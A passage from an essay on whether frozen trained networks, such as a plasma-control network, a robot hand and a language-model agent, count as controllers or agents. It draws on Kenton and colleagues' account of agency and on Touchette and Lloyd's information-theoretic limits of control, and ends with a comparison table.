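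The words "in general" allow exceptions, and a frozen network with memory may be one. With b = -1, the adaptive rule for the one-number plant produces the states 8, 12, 6, 3. Its first move wrongly raises the state from 8 to 12. The rule infers from this result that b is negative and goes back to halving the state.

Its policy changed if "policy" means the map from the current state to an action, which reversed, but not if it means the map from whole histories to actions, which stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their method, which can label something a decision or not depending on which variables the investigator includes in the model. In one version of their setup, the mouse faces the same choice in many rounds and can learn from earlier ones. If each flip of the cube counts as a round, the robot hand's network did something similar when the simulated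 physics changed, since its flips slowed and then recovered.

A language-model agent may be the clearest exception. Kenton and colleagues say that humans reliably count as agents partly because it is easy to tell them what has changed. If somebody told a frozen language model that two keys in a game had swapped functions, it would probably press different keys. Its success in games without instructions suggests that it could often discover the swap itself. The memoryless plasma network has no comparable way to respond if somebody reverses the wiring of its coils.

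The wider version of the definition, which includes the creation process, is too broad to distinguish feedback from playback. The Brute would have found a different recording if an Atari game had worked differently, so a recording and the search that produced it qualify together. So do a sprinkler timer and the gardener who sets it. Kenton and colleagues were trying to detect goal-directedness, which may well come from the creation process, but a recording produced by such a process still can't correct for a push.

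### What the trainer could not know

If a frozen policy counts as an agent only together with its training, one might conclude that the training did all the controlling. On this view, the designers chose the goal, the training algorithm set the weights, and the network only carries out what they determined.

Writing the feedback law and training the TCV network fixed a response to each possible observation, but did not determine which observations would arrive. In the one-number plant, the feedback law corrected for the push of 3.2 using information that did not exist when the law was written. Similarly, every sensor reading that the TCV network used to hold the plasma arrived after training had ended.

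Changing the disturbance while keeping the weights fixed changes the network's corrections, and so does loading different weights while keeping the disturbance fixed. Training therefore explains why the network responds to a drift the way it does, and the drift explains why it made a particular correction at a particular moment. Training doesn't deserve all the credit for control, just as the factory that made a thermostat doesn't control the temperature of the bedroom where it is installed.

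The objection is right about some cases, such as when the Brute's recording plays back in a deterministic game, because the search has already encountered everything that will happen. A complete list of possibilities, such as a chess tablebase, is different. Its builders covered every reply an opponent could make, but they did not know which reply a given opponent would choose, and the winning move often depends on that choice.

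Other cases fall in between. Suppose a robot arm uses its instruction only to choose among ten remembered places. If all ten are equally likely, the instruction supplies log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, none of it about where the object is. Training supplied the rest of the path to the object. The arm may still use a lot of new information to correct its own position.

Credit for control can be shared. At TCV, the researchers chose the targets, training produced the response rule, and the network made the corrections. Block gave the people who wrote his conversation table all the credit for its intelligence. That may be fair, since they could do all their thinking beforehand, but nobody could have corrected the plasma's drift before it happened.

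### How much the late information is worth

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a controller can gain from observing the plant. They measure uncertainty about the plant's state X by its entropy,

H(X) = -Σ p(x) · log2 p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of state x. A state that could equally well be any of eight values has an entropy of 3 bits, and a state known for certain has none. The mutual information I(X;C) measures how much the controller's choice of action, C, depends on the state:

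I(X;C) = H(X) + H(C) - H(X,C)

where H(X,C) is the entropy of the two together. It is zero if the action tells an observer nothing about the state. The limit is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is how much a feedback controller reduces the state's entropy in one action, and ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could reduce it. Each bit of information from the plant can therefore reduce uncertainty by at most one extra bit. Their longer follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, specifies that the open-loop term is the largest reduction from any starting distribution, not just the actual one.

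The proof treats the plant, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays the same. If the controller begins with no information about the plant, any entropy the plant loses must appear elsewhere in the system. A controller whose state is already correlated with the plant's can use up that correlation to lower the plant's entropy further, and the mutual information between them measures how much correlation there is to use.

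Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a plant whose state is either 0 or 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. Always leaving the state alone or always flipping it keeps the entropy at 1 bit, so the open-loop term is zero. A controller that measures the state first can use that one bit of information to flip every 1 and leave every 0. The state is then certain to be 0, so the entropy has fallen by 1 bit.

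That controller is a table with two rows. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. The final state is then 0 in only 90% of runs, which leaves an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the reduction again equals the limit. A network with the same responses would perform the same, regardless of when the responses were worked out, because the formula contains only the probabilities of states and actions. A recording always has zero mutual information with the state, because its next action doesn't depend on the state.

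The limit also shows why an unstable plant needs observations. Touchette and Lloyd discuss a chaotic system in which small uncertainties grow at every step. In the plasma model, where errors grow by 10% per step, the uncertainty grows by log2(1.1), or about 0.14 bits, per step under any open-loop action. A controller has to gain at least that much information per step to keep the uncertainty constant.

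Information is not enough for control, though. In the one-number plant, the law u = +0.5x depends on the state just as closely as u = -0.5x does, but it makes every error 50% larger. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, because a heating system that holds a room at a constant but wrong temperature leaves no uncertainty about the state. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions, which can penalize a state for being far from the target.

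The limit also does not simply add up over a long run. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak. The sum counts only how each action depends on the state at that moment, but a controller with memory can also use earlier measurements. For such controllers, including the robot hand's network, the one-step limit therefore helps explain why observation helps, but does not provide a way to calculate how well they can do over a whole trial.

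### The accounts side by side

The table applies each account to the finished system, except in the last row, which includes the process that created the system. The robot arm heads for a remembered place, and the question is whether it controls its distance from the object. Frankfurt's account and the 1943 account share a row because they lead to the same results in these cases, if guidance by a mechanism counts. In the row for repeated success, each system's task counts as its plan.

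"Depends" means that the verdict varies with interpretation. For feedback toward a goal, it depends on whether the arm's goal is the object or the place, and on whether a language-model agent is already correcting errors while it is still working out a game's rules. For repeated success and effectiveness, it depends on which circumstances count. For a learned response, it depends on whether the training was the system's own learning. For adaptation, it depends on whether a change in memory or context is a change of policy.

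| Account | Thermostat | Replayed Atari recording | Collision-avoidance table | Plasma network | Robot arm | Robot hand | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback toward a goal, or readiness to correct | yes | no | yes | yes | depends | yes | depends |
| Repeated success in varied circumstances | yes | no | yes | yes | depends | depends | depends |
| Effectiveness judged from outside | yes | depends | yes | yes | depends | yes | yes |
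| Response built by the system's own learning | no | no | no | depends | depends | depends | depends |
| Would change its policy if its actions had different effects | no | no | no | no | no | depends | depends |
| The same, including its creation process | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
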